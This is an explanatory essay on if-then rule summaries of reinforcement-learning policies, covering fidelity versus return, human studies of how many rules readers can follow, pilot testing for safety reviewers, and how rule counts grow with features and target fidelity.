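# Policy summaries people can check: fidelity, complexity and small rule sets

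## What a policy summary is and what makes a good one

A policy summary is a description of how a trained agent behaves, short and plain enough for a person to check. It is often a handful of if-then rules. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. This training usually produces a neural network, which may act very well but which nobody can read, so people inspect the summary instead.

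Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, presented summarizing an agent's strategy as a research problem of its own. People need to know beforehand what an agent is likely to do so that they can choose between agents, work alongside them and decide how much autonomy to grant them. Amir et al. suggested that a good summary covers the states its users care about and stays at a reasonable length, though covering more states tends to make a summary longer.

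### A small grid with lava

In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) used a task in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. One cell is the goal and some are lava. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a bonus of up to 0.9 for a short route. Stepping into lava brings a penalty of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other move earns no reward.

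The *state* is the situation at one moment: here, the layout of the grid and the agent's position and heading. The *action* is what the agent does next. A *policy*, written π, maps each state to an action. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over a run, and researchers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that the agent tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

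Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ the reward for the second and so on, and the expectation E averages over the runs that the policy produces. With γ = 0.9, a goal worth 1 counts for 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, if the agent reaches it on its tenth move, because the count starts at zero. Reaching the goal later therefore gives a lower return, even without a bonus for speed.

A person could solve this task at a glance, but the network that solves it is much harder to follow. Its input is a picture of 40 by 40 pixels with three colour values each, or 4,800 numbers. Its three convolutional layers, which scan the picture for patterns, have more than 27,000 weights, based on the filter sizes that McCarthy and colleagues list. The agent's behaviour depends on all of these weights together, and no single one represents "avoid lava", so someone who printed them out would learn almost nothing about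 what the agent does at the edge of a lava cell.

Listing an agent's behaviour state by state hardly helps, because there are usually too many states. A three-by-two block of cells in front of the agent, each holding lava, wall, goal or nothing, already has 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, even if many never occur. Amir and colleagues gave the example of autonomous vehicles, whose states combine speed, weather, road conditions and readings from several kinds of sensor, and judged a full listing typically infeasible. So a summary has to generalise over many states, and any generalisation can be wrong about some of them.

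This sets it apart from an explanation of one decision. An explanation of why the agent just turned left, such as a map of which parts of the picture mattered, covers a single action after the fact. A policy summary also has to cover choices the agent has not made yet. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) defines a complete explanation as a human-readable function that represents the agent's policy, which is a demanding standard. If-then rules can meet it, but selected clips of behaviour cannot, because the viewer has to generalise from them.

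The field has no settled vocabulary. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) uses "policy summary" mainly for such clips and for lists of critical states, and classifies rules that imitate a network as "surrogate models". The survey covers more than 250 papers and counts 34 works on surrogate models of policies. Of these, 17 use decision trees and only two use if-then rules, so there is little literature on summaries made of if-then rules.

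### Measuring a three-rule summary

Suppose someone watches the lava agent cross ten grids, ten moves each, and writes down three rules to read in order, stopping at the first that matches:

1. If the goal is to the left, turn left.
2. If the cell ahead is lava, turn right.
3. If the cell ahead is a wall, turn right.

In every other state, the summary predicts a move forward. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Each of the 100 logged states is counted in the first row that fits it, and the last column is for a fourth rule introduced later.

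| What the agent faces | States | Network's action | Three rules | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal to the left | 8 | left | left | left |
| Lava ahead, no wall to the right | 14 | right | right | right |
| Lava ahead, wall to the right | 6 | left | right | left |
| Wall ahead | 12 | right in 10, left in 2 | right | right |
| Anything else | 60 | forward in 57, right in 3 | forward | forward |

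Because the rules name an action for every state, they form a policy in their own right, a *surrogate* π̂ that copies π. *Fidelity* is the share of states in which the two agree. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a method for turning game-playing networks into simpler models, write it as

$$F(\hat{\pi}, \pi) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

where S is the set of states under comparison and the indicator equals 1 when the actions match and 0 when they do not. The three rules agree with the network in 8 + 14 + 10 + 57 = 89 of the 100 states, so their fidelity is 89%. Exact matching only makes sense when there are a few distinct actions. Where the action is a number, such as how hard to accelerate, two policies will almost never coincide exactly, and *ORCAID* (2026), a rule-based method for that setting, aims for a small surrogate whose actions are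 close to the original's.

The *return of the surrogate* is what π̂ earns when it controls the agent itself. Without the speed bonus and with γ at 0.9, a network that reaches the goal on the tenth move in every grid has an average return of 0.39. If the six states with lava ahead and a wall to the right come from six different grids, the surrogate could fail in all six. In those states, the three rules turn the agent to face the wall, turn it again and send it back the way it came. If it is still wandering when time runs out, and the other disagreements add no moves, the surrogate succeeds in four of the ten grids. Its average return is then about 0.15, or 40% of the network's, even though it agrees with the network in 89% of states.

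*Complexity* is a count of what a summary contains, such as rules and literals. A literal is one elementary test, like "the cell ahead is lava". The toy summary has three rules and three literals.

A model has *simulatability* if a reader can step through every calculation in reasonable time, starting from the inputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, described such a model as fully understood. He distinguished the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction, because a large model may need little work per prediction. A deep decision tree, for example, may have hundreds of branches but need only a few tests for any given case. Lipton therefore refused to call rules interpretable by nature, and thought that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

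In the toy example, reading the whole summary means reading three literals. To find the action for one state, a reader works down the list until a rule matches, which takes one test when the goal is to the left, two when lava is ahead and three otherwise, or 2.64 on average over the log. These counts are stand-ins for measurements on people. Qian and colleagues measured people directly. They showed 50 participants states from the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* together with a decision tree, asked which action the tree would choose, and recorded accuracy and response time. Because such studies are slow and costly, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) proposed two automatic substitutes in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They rewrite each policy as a plain program with every operation spelled out, then measure its size in bytes, for the effort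 of reading all of it, and its running time per step, for the effort of working out one action. They object to the usual count of tree nodes for the same reason as Lipton, that nobody visits every node to reach a decision.

A fourth rule can be added between the first and the second: if the cell ahead is lava and there is a wall to the right, turn left. It corrects the six bad states and raises fidelity from 89% to 95%. The summary now has four rules and five literals. A reader who checks the literals one by one, abandoning a rule as soon as a test fails, needs an average of 3.70 tests per state, 40% more than before. Most of the extra tests are in states that the new rule does not affect, because the reader has to check that it doesn't apply before moving on.

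The return rises from 40% of the network's to 100%, although five states are still wrong. The recovery is complete because the example assumes that those five mistakes are harmless, but the point applies more generally. Fidelity counts every state equally, even though a mistake at a fork between two equally good routes does no harm and a mistake beside lava can ruin the whole run.

Real surrogates can also agree with the original agent more often yet perform worse. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Qian and colleagues copied an agent trained with the DQN algorithm. Their decision tree agreed with it in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% and earned 198.4%. The original was one of their weaker agents, so an inaccurate copy had room to do better. They also found policies that always took the same action. Any surrogate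 matches such a policy perfectly, so 100% fidelity there reflects the policy rather than the method.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a related failure outside reinforcement learning, in networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates tracked the network closely but predicted worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data. They copied most of what the network did but missed the part that made it useful. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) treat fidelity, task performance and cognitive load as separate measures, but acknowledge that cognitive load is hard to quantify.

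### Describing the network or replacing it

How much each of these numbers matters depends on what happens to the rules afterwards. In a *post-hoc summary* the network stays in control and the rules only describe it. An *interpretable policy* takes over: the rules drive the agent and the network goes in a drawer, if there ever was one. (Some methods learn the rules directly.)

With an interpretable policy, low fidelity doesn't mislead readers, because the policy they read is the one that runs. It lowers the return instead. The three toy rules would make a poor controller that gets stuck in six grids out of ten, but they would describe its behavior exactly.

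A post-hoc summary leaves the agent's return unchanged, but it can mislead the reader. Suppose the network drives straight on in one of the 14 states with lava ahead and an open cell to the right. Fidelity falls by only one point, and the summary still includes the rule "if the cell ahead is lava, turn right". A safety reviewer will take that rule as reassurance about the failure the review was supposed to catch. A high return for the surrogate doesn't show that the summary is accurate, because the surrogate is not what runs. For the same reason, the logistic regression that doubled the lander's return is a worse description of the lander than the tree. Qian and colleagues treat return as their primary measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic, which suits a surrogate meant to replace the agent but would be the wrong order for one meant to describe it.

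Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against post-hoc models in general. An explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, so any explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and readers often can't tell where. A surrogate can also match a model's predictions using different reasoning. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions with a rule about race that the model never uses. She proposed calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which is close to what "summary" means here.

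McCarthy and colleagues chose to summarize a trained network rather than replace it with a simpler policy. They argued that earlier attempts to turn networks into trees or programs had lost performance, and that performance might reasonably come first where safety is at stake. A separate summary also works for any kind of policy. Rudin disputes the premise that simpler models perform worse, at least for data with meaningful features, where she finds that they often do about as well as complex ones. In reinforcement learning the evidence is mixed. Kohler and colleagues distilled expert networks into roughly 40,000 small policies and found that on LunarLander, up to a point, making a policy easier to follow did not reduce its reward. On the Atari game *Seaquest*, whose state they described with 180 numbers, none of their small policies solved the game. The case for keeping the network as the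 policy is weak on easy tasks and stronger on hard ones, where it is also hardest to write a short description that is accurate.

### The question from 2022

McCarthy and colleagues built their summary for the lava grid with an algorithm that learns small sets of rules. In their section on future work, they wrote that a trade-off between a summary's complexity and how much information a person can process "will always remain". They suggested that scalable rule-based summaries that stay simple for their readers "may provide a middle solution".

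They tested neither statement. The "always" in the first is a little too strong, because an agent that only ever moves forward can be summarized in one line with perfect fidelity. The trade-off begins when the policy contains more distinctions than the reader can follow. The second statement is a conjecture, hedged with "may", and its main claim is about scalability, for which a single five-by-five grid cannot provide evidence.

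One way to make the conjecture precise is to write C(f) for the size of the smallest rule set that reaches fidelity f on a given policy, and B for the largest rule set that a person can check reliably. A middle solution exists for that policy if C(f) is no greater than B at a fidelity high enough for the purpose. To count the question as resolved in favour of small rule sets, one would want evidence on each part of that sentence:

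- Fidelity has to be sufficient for the decision that depends on the summary, and it has to hold in the states where a mistake is expensive. An average of 95% could leave out every lava cell.
- The size has to be one at which people given the rules do predict the agent's actions, accurately and in acceptable time. A low count of rules or literals is only indirect evidence of this.
- Both have to hold for the same summary as tasks grow. If C(f) climbs with the number of features or actions while B stays where human attention puts it, then small rule sets are a solution for small tasks.

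The last condition looks the hardest to meet. Kohler and colleagues modelled which properties of a task best predicted how simple its good policies could be, and the number of values in the state was the most important on both of their measures. But they were testing small policies as candidates for control, and judged them by reward. A summary that only describes a network can leave out some behaviour and still be useful, if its reader knows what is missing.

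## How many rules a person can follow

B, the largest rule set that a person can check reliably, has to be estimated from evidence about people. Memory research is an appealing place to start because it provides definite numbers.

### Seven items, four chunks and a printed page

The best-known number is seven, from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller noted that people can hold about seven digits in immediate memory. Seven also turned up in other experiments, but he suspected that this was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

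Miller counted the limit in *chunks*, units that a person already knows well enough to treat as one thing, because it does not apply to the amount of information. In one experiment he described, people could repeat about nine binary digits or about five short English words, although a word from a list of a thousand carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit. A beginner in Morse code hears every dot and dash separately. With practice, the operator hears letters, then words, and remembers far more of the message. The psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers until he could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. Volunteers who studied the same trick for only five or ten minutes gained much less.

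Cowan put the limit lower in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), estimating three to five chunks, with an average of about four, when people can't rehearse or group the material. The limit also depends on the kind of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* points out that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit.

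These experiments don't set a maximum of seven rules, or of four. A rule may not be a single chunk: "If the cell ahead is lava, turn right" may be one chunk for someone who has worked with the lava grid for a month, and several for a newcomer. More importantly, the experiments test what people can recall once the material is gone, whereas readers can keep a summary in front of them. They don't have to remember rule 2 while reading rule 9, because they can look back at it.

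Memory still matters, but how much a reader must remember from one line to the next depends on the question. To find out what the agent will do in one particular state, the reader checks each rule in turn and needs to remember only the state, since rules that don't match can be forgotten. A list of a thousand rules would take a very long time to read this way, but it would hardly strain anyone's memory.

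To check whether the rules ever steer the agent into lava, the reader has to think about how they interact. In an unordered rule set whose rules name different actions, two rules might match the same state and disagree, so a careful reader compares them in pairs. With *n* rules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four rules, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. A working-memory limit of about four chunks could well make this harder, although it's unclear how many chunks a pair of rules takes up. Safety reviewers usually care more about this kind of question than about any single state, and a rule set small enough for checking a single state may be far too large for answering it.

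### What a longer rule set costs its reader

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured some of these difficulties directly. They used decision sets (another name for rule sets). In a typical rule, an alien in certain settings or moods would want certain groups of food. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could control the size exactly, and chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Half of the experiments were about recipes and half about medicines.

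They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 150 people in each of six experiments. They dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, along with six people who spent more than five minutes on one question, which left 367. Each person answered three kinds of question:

- Simulation: given the rules and a situation, what would the system recommend?
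- Verification: does this recommendation agree with the rules?
- Counterfactual: if one detail of the situation changed, would the recommendation go from right to wrong, or the reverse?

The instructions put accuracy first and speed second. The extra times below are estimates from regressions the researchers fitted to the correct answers. The lower figure comes from one domain and the higher from the other.

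| What varied | Values tested | Extra time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the rule set | 2, 5, 10 | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| Terms in each line's output | 2, 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| Concepts defined for the rule set | 1, 3, 5 | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| Times each input appeared | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added only eight or nine seconds. The effects of line count and output length were statistically significant in just one of the two domains, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. New concepts slowed people down in both domains, each adding about as much time as five or six extra lines.

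A new concept here is a named combination of inputs. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study of the same three factors that used only verification questions, gives the example of an alien that counts as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. Lage and colleagues found that people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when each line spelled the combination out in full than when it used a name, even though a name saves the reader from going through the same combination repeatedly.

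This looks like a contradiction of the work on chunks, but I don't think it is one.

Miller thought that naming a group helped only once translating between the group and its name was almost automatic, and a participant who had just learned what "windy" meant was like the volunteers who had studied for five minutes. Lage and colleagues also mention work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable concepts sometimes made people faster. So replacing a repeated condition with an invented name shortens a summary but may make it slower to use, at least until readers know the name well.

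None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, but people may still follow ten rules less reliably than two. Participants could take as long as they liked and knew that accuracy came first, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower because people preferred a late guess to no answer. The analysis also excluded everyone who had struggled with the practice questions. The longest rule set tested for length had ten rules, so the figure of about one second per line cannot be assumed to hold at 50.

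The type of question mattered more than length. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were less than a quarter as high. A reviewer who asks whether the agent would still turn right without the wall is asking a counterfactual question, so a limit based only on simulation questions would be too high for that reviewer.

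### Whether a clearer model helps people catch mistakes

Being able to follow a model helps a reviewer only if they also notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights and prediction or only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price in nearly every case, so the groups differed in how the model was presented.

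People predicted the model's output best when they could see its weights and it had only two features. Those who saw the weights of an eight-feature model did worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. A full description of just eight weights can evidently be so much to take in that readers do better without it.

Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The exception was an experiment in which participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, and among them the gap essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights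 overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment.

These participants were pricing one apartment at a time, which matters for someone judging a policy summary. The researchers had instead read the model's weights, seen that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and invented an apartment to expose the problem. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Reading the rules in search of bad cases is closer to what a safety reviewer does. The clear model helped with that task, but the evidence is one anecdote about experts, not an experiment.

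One easy precaution for a reviewer who does go through individual states is to decide what the agent should do before looking at the action the rules give. Another is to have software flag unusual states. The evidence for flagging is stronger, because the last experiment tested a warning directly. The experiment in which people made their own estimates first also changed what they saw when they gave their final answer, so that change may explain the benefit.

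### Trees, text and the people reading them

In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) used a simulated car on a three-lane highway, which makes their study more relevant to agents' policies than those with apartment prices and alien recipes. They explained the car's policy in four formats: a decision tree, a written description, a simplified and indented version of that description, and a program of if-else statements.

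Each of the 231 participants got one format. They watched a one-minute video of the car, then saw four short clips and predicted the car's next actions from five options. They then made the same four predictions again with the explanation in front of them. People with the tree answered an estimated 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people with the ordinary text, and an estimated 1.3 more than people with the simplified text.

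Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, so asking readers whether they like a summary is a poor substitute for testing whether they can use it. In the alien experiments, the ratings did mostly track response times, but Lage and colleagues warn that online workers may prefer tasks they can finish quickly because they earn a higher rate of pay.

Readers also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Participants with little experience of computer science predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. Some of those who got the program found it discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless". A limit that engineers set by testing one another may therefore be wrong for the operators or inspectors who will read the summary.

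In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built an interface that answers questions about an agent's policy with pictures, and they report that it gave non-experts a better understanding than a text-based method did. They worried that listing every condition behind an action would overwhelm people, so the interface lets users choose which explanation to open. This reduces how much a reader sees at once, but someone checking the whole policy must still open every explanation.

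The highway study by Tambwekar and colleagues cannot supply a value for B because it explained a real policy without varying the size of the explanation. The alien experiments by Lage and colleagues cannot either, because the rules they varied in size did not describe an agent. Qian and colleagues timed people as they traced a tree for *Ms. Pac-Man*, which at least shows that such measurements are practical for a trained game-playing agent.

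### Is size the right thing to count?

There is a case for abandoning size altogether as a measure of interpretability. Lage and colleagues cite work by Allahyari and Lavesson and by Elomaa in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. They also cite Kulesza and colleagues, who studied explanations of a recommendation system and found that complete explanations were important for helping people understand accurately how the system worked.

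The lava grid shows how a longer rule can be clearer. One rule in the four-rule list is "if the cell ahead is lava, turn right." It has only one literal, but a reader who uses it on its own will get some states wrong, because it applies only when neither of the two rules above it does. A standalone version needs three literals: "if the cell ahead is lava, the goal is not to the left and there is no wall to the right, turn right." A reader can use this version correctly without reading the rules above it. In a user study cited by Lage and colleagues, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list.

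A longer rule might also sound more convincing just because it gives readers more details to agree with. Bussone and colleagues, whom Lage and colleagues also cite, found that overly detailed explanations from medical decision software increased people's trust and made them rely on the software too much. Readers may find a long rule plausible even if they can't apply it or the agent doesn't obey it.

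These objections rule out some uses of a rule count. Ten short rules in familiar words may be easier to follow than five that depend on invented concepts, and a rule count can't be compared directly with a number of tree nodes. But when the format and vocabulary stayed the same, extra lines still tended to take longer to read. Part of the evidence for larger models is actually evidence for completeness. An extra rule that corrects a wrong answer, like the fourth rule for the lava grid, is worth the extra reading time until readers start to lose track.

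An algorithm can easily produce a 4-rule and a 16-rule version of the same summary, so it makes sense to generate versions of different sizes and then choose between them based on readers' performance.

### Setting a limit with a small pilot

Before anyone reads a rule, whoever commissions the summary should decide what the reader has to do, how long the reader has, and how often the answer must be right. Setting that pass mark afterwards makes it too easy to approve whichever summary already exists. They can then test summaries of several sizes and choose the largest one that passes.

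All the numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer looks at a picture of a lava grid and uses the rules to work out the agent's next move. The reviewer must answer within 30 seconds and be right at least 90% of the time. The team extracts sets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rules from the same network, using the same literals. A different group of ten people reads each set, so that nobody learns the grid on an easy version. Each person answers questions about 20 states, and a late answer counts as wrong.

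| Rules | Correct and on time, out of 200 | Share | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 194 | 97% | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 190 | 95% | 14 seconds |
| 16 | 184 | 92% | 22 seconds |
| 32 | 150 | 75% | 29 seconds |

The largest set that passes has 16 rules, and it passes narrowly. With 200 independent answers, the standard error on 92% would be about 1.9 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below 90%. The answers also aren't independent, because each person gave 20 of them. Suppose that 11 of the 16 errors came from two people who had never programmed. Those two would have been right 72.5% of the time, and the other eight 97% of the time. If the real reviewers are like those two, 16 rules is too many. The team can test the 16-rule set on more people like the real reviewers, or use the 8-rule set instead.

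The reviewer also needs to know whether the rules ever send the agent into lava. To test this, the team plants one dangerous rule in each set and gives ten people ten minutes to find a state in which it does harm. At least nine must succeed. Suppose all ten succeed with 4 rules, nine with 8, six with 16 and two with 32. The limit for this task is then 8 rules, and since the reviewer has to do both tasks, the limit for the summary is also 8. This limit is provisional, because even if only 70% of all potential readers could find the fault, nine or more people in a group of ten would still succeed about 15% of the time.

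A high score may reflect common sense instead of the rules if the answers are easy to guess. For example, anyone can guess that a trained agent will turn away from lava. Lage and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about aliens, and Tambwekar and colleagues first asked for predictions without an explanation. A pilot can include a group that never sees the rules. If that group gets 80% right, a score of 92% with the rules is much less impressive. The test should also include states where the rules call for a surprising move, because readers who guess will get those wrong.

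The team should mark answers against the rules, not the network, so that it can tell a confusing summary from an inaccurate one. Both problems make a reviewer's predictions of the network less accurate. If people follow the rules correctly 95% of the time and the rules have 89% fidelity, like the three toy rules for the lava grid, people will predict the network correctly in about 85% of states. This estimate assumes the two kinds of error are unrelated and ignores the occasional case where someone misapplies the rules but still predicts the network correctly.

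Testing four sizes of rule set with ten readers each takes 40 people, and testing more formats multiplies that number. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes using simulated readers to decide which designs to test on people. The limit found in the pilot applies only to the rules as presented there. If someone later rewrites the eight rules around a new concept, the pilot has to be run again, even though the number of rules hasn't changed.

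## Why higher fidelity needs more rules

A pilot with readers gives a value for B to compare with C(f), the size of the smallest rule set that reaches fidelity f. Simple geometry gives a rough estimate of C(f) before anyone extracts a rule.

### A slanted boundary and a staircase of rules

Suppose a car's policy depends on two features, its speed x and its closeness y to an obstacle, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network makes the car brake whenever x + y is above 1 and coast otherwise. On a square with speed along the bottom and closeness up the side, the boundary between braking and coasting is a diagonal line. Suppose also that the car's states are spread evenly over the square.

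Rules that test one feature at a time can only draw horizontal and vertical edges. The single rule "if closeness is at least 0.5, brake" gets two triangles wrong, which together cover 25% of the square. Two rules halve the error to 12.5%:

1. If closeness is at least 0.75, brake.
2. If speed is at least 0.5 and closeness is at least 0.25, brake.

More rules make a finer staircase. Divide the speed axis into n equal strips and give each strip one rule, whose closeness threshold is the height of the diagonal at the middle of the strip. The mistakes in a strip form two right triangles with legs of length 1/(2n), so each has an area of 1/(8n²). Over all n strips, the disagreement rate is

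$$\varepsilon = n \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8n^2} = \frac{1}{4n}$$

Five rules therefore leave 5% disagreement, 25 rules leave 1% and 100 rules leave 0.25%, so halving the disagreement takes twice as many rules. With one rule per strip, no other choice of thresholds gives less disagreement. Leaving the first strip without a rule lowers the rate only slightly, to 1/(4n + 2).

An oblique rule tests a weighted sum of features. The oblique rule "if speed plus closeness is above 1, brake" copies the same policy exactly. *Geometric Decision Tree* (2010) describes the same problem in decision trees, which need many single-feature splits to approximate a slanted boundary and so grow large. Some rule learners, such as *ORCAID*, use oblique tests for this reason.

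The number of rules therefore depends on how well the agent's decision boundary lines up with the features. The condition "if the cell ahead is lava" needs no staircase of rules, because the feature's value changes where the agent's action changes.

### What happens with more features

If we add a third feature z, the slipperiness of the road, and the car brakes when x + y + z is above 1.5, the rules need a slipperiness threshold for each combination of speed and closeness. Dividing speed and closeness into 25 intervals each gives 625 combinations, and the boundary passes through about three-quarters of them. This layout therefore needs roughly 470 rules to reduce the disagreement to about 1%, compared with 25 rules for two features.

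With k features in the sum and n intervals for each, there are about n^(k−1) combinations. The table gives this estimate for five and 25 intervals. It is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the exact count depends on the slope and position of the boundary.

| Features in the sum | Rules for about 5% disagreement | Rules for about 1% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 625 |
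| 4 | 125 | 15,625 |
| 8 | 78,000 | 6 billion |

Yes-or-no features can also make the number of rules grow sharply. If an agent stops when at least five of its nine warning lights are on, an exact rule set needs one rule for every group of five lights, which makes 126 rules of five literals each. A single oblique rule can replace them all by checking whether the number of lights that are on is at least five.

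A theorem from July 2026 extends the staircase argument to boundaries of almost any shape. It covers ordered rule lists whose literals compare one feature with a threshold. The thresholds divide each of d features into n intervals that the agent visits equally often, and n is the *resolution*. The disagreement rate of the best such list is at most

$$\varepsilon_n \le \frac{C\,\rho_{\max}\,P}{n}$$

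Here P is the area of the boundary between the network's actions (its length, if there are two features), and ρ_max is the highest density of visits. C is a constant that depends on d and on how unevenly the visits spread along each feature. Disagreement falls as O(1/n).

In the proof, the thresholds cut the space into a grid of boxes, and each box gets the action that the network takes most often there. A box entirely on one side of the boundary produces no mistakes, so all the mistakes are in boxes that the boundary crosses. These boxes lie in a thin band around the boundary, and the band's volume shrinks in proportion to P/n. That volume times the highest density of visits is an upper bound on how often the agent is in the band.

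The argument holds only if the features have a limited range and the boundary has finite area. The agent's visits must also be spread out, so that they don't concentrate on a single point or surface or thin to nothing along any feature. An agent that balances a pole may come close to violating this condition by staying near the line between pushing left and pushing right, where a staircase makes its mistakes. The bound still holds if the density of visits there is finite, but ρ_max is large, which raises the rule count.

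A matching lower bound shows that the 1/n rate is the best possible for a flat, slanted boundary under uniform visits. Such a boundary crosses on the order of n^(d−1) boxes. In a fixed share of these boxes, it cuts off a sizeable piece, and the list must get either that piece or the rest of the box wrong. Each box has volume 1/n^d, so the total disagreement is at least a constant divided by n. To reach disagreement ε, the list therefore has to distinguish on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) boxes. In a numerical check on synthetic boundaries with two, three and four features, the exponents for the disagreement were −0.995, −1.060 and −1.045, against a predicted −1. The exponents for the number of crossed boxes were 1.000, 2.011 and 2.909, against predictions of 1, 2 and 3.

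The lower bound is a count of boxes, but one rule can cover many boxes. If there are eight features but the boundary depends on the sum of only two, it still crosses on the order of n⁷ boxes, but about n rules are enough because they can ignore the other six features. An estimate of a summary's length should therefore be based on the number of features the policy trades off against one another, which may be far smaller than the number it takes as input.

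### Rule counts on three control tasks

The theorem describes the best possible list, but a learning algorithm may find a worse one. The accompanying experiments used three standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-link arm by applying torque at the joint between the links. LunarLander is the simulated spacecraft landing. The resolution ranged from 2 to 12, with 15 trained networks each for CartPole and Acrobot and five for LunarLander.

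The lists are learned through DAgger, a training loop that lets the current list control the agent, records the network's action for each state the agent reaches, and adds those states and actions to the training data. The table shows the coarsest and finest lists, with returns averaged over the middle half of the runs and approximate rule counts.

| Task | Features | Resolution 2 | Resolution 12 | Network's return |
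|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 9 rules, return 210 | 120 rules, return 479.6 | 489.8 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 12 rules, return −87.2 | 85 rules, return −84.7 | −84.3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 20 rules, return −201 | 300 rules, return 155 | 221 |

Fidelity rose with resolution on all three tasks. It passed 95% by resolution 8 on CartPole and Acrobot but levelled off near 78% on LunarLander.

Acrobot is the encouraging case. One of its lists at resolution 2 has 11 rules and 16 literals. When the links move in opposite directions, the first two rules push the joint roughly the way the outer link is already swinging, as a person might pump a swing. Lists of this size succeeded in 87% of attempts, and raising the rule count sevenfold added only 2.5 points of return.

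On CartPole, the nine-rule lists agreed with the network in about 90% of states but almost never solved the task, because the agent has to keep the pole up for hundreds of steps and small errors accumulate. About 34 rules, at resolution 3, raised the return to 473.3, just below the 475 that counts as solved. The longest rule set that Lage and colleagues used to measure the effect of length had ten lines, less than a third as many. At resolution 4 the list was longer but the return dipped, because the new thresholds were badly placed relative to the boundary.

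Decision trees did better than the lists on CartPole. Averaged over all six resolutions, the lists scored 78.5 points lower than ordinary trees and 76.2 lower than trees from VIPER, a method that gives extra weight to states where the choice of action matters. The lists scored lower with all 15 networks. On Acrobot, they scored 15.0 points lower than ordinary trees and 14.0 lower than VIPER trees. On both tasks, the lists scored about 60 points higher than a simpler unordered rule set.

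A tree can share one test among all the branches below it, but a rule list has to repeat the test in every rule that needs it. Moving the thresholds to the points a tree would choose did not close the gap. However, the average gap of 78.5 overstates the deficit of the longer lists. CartPole's return cannot exceed 500, so a list that scores 479.6 can trail a tree by at most 20.4 points, and most of the average gap must come from the coarser lists.

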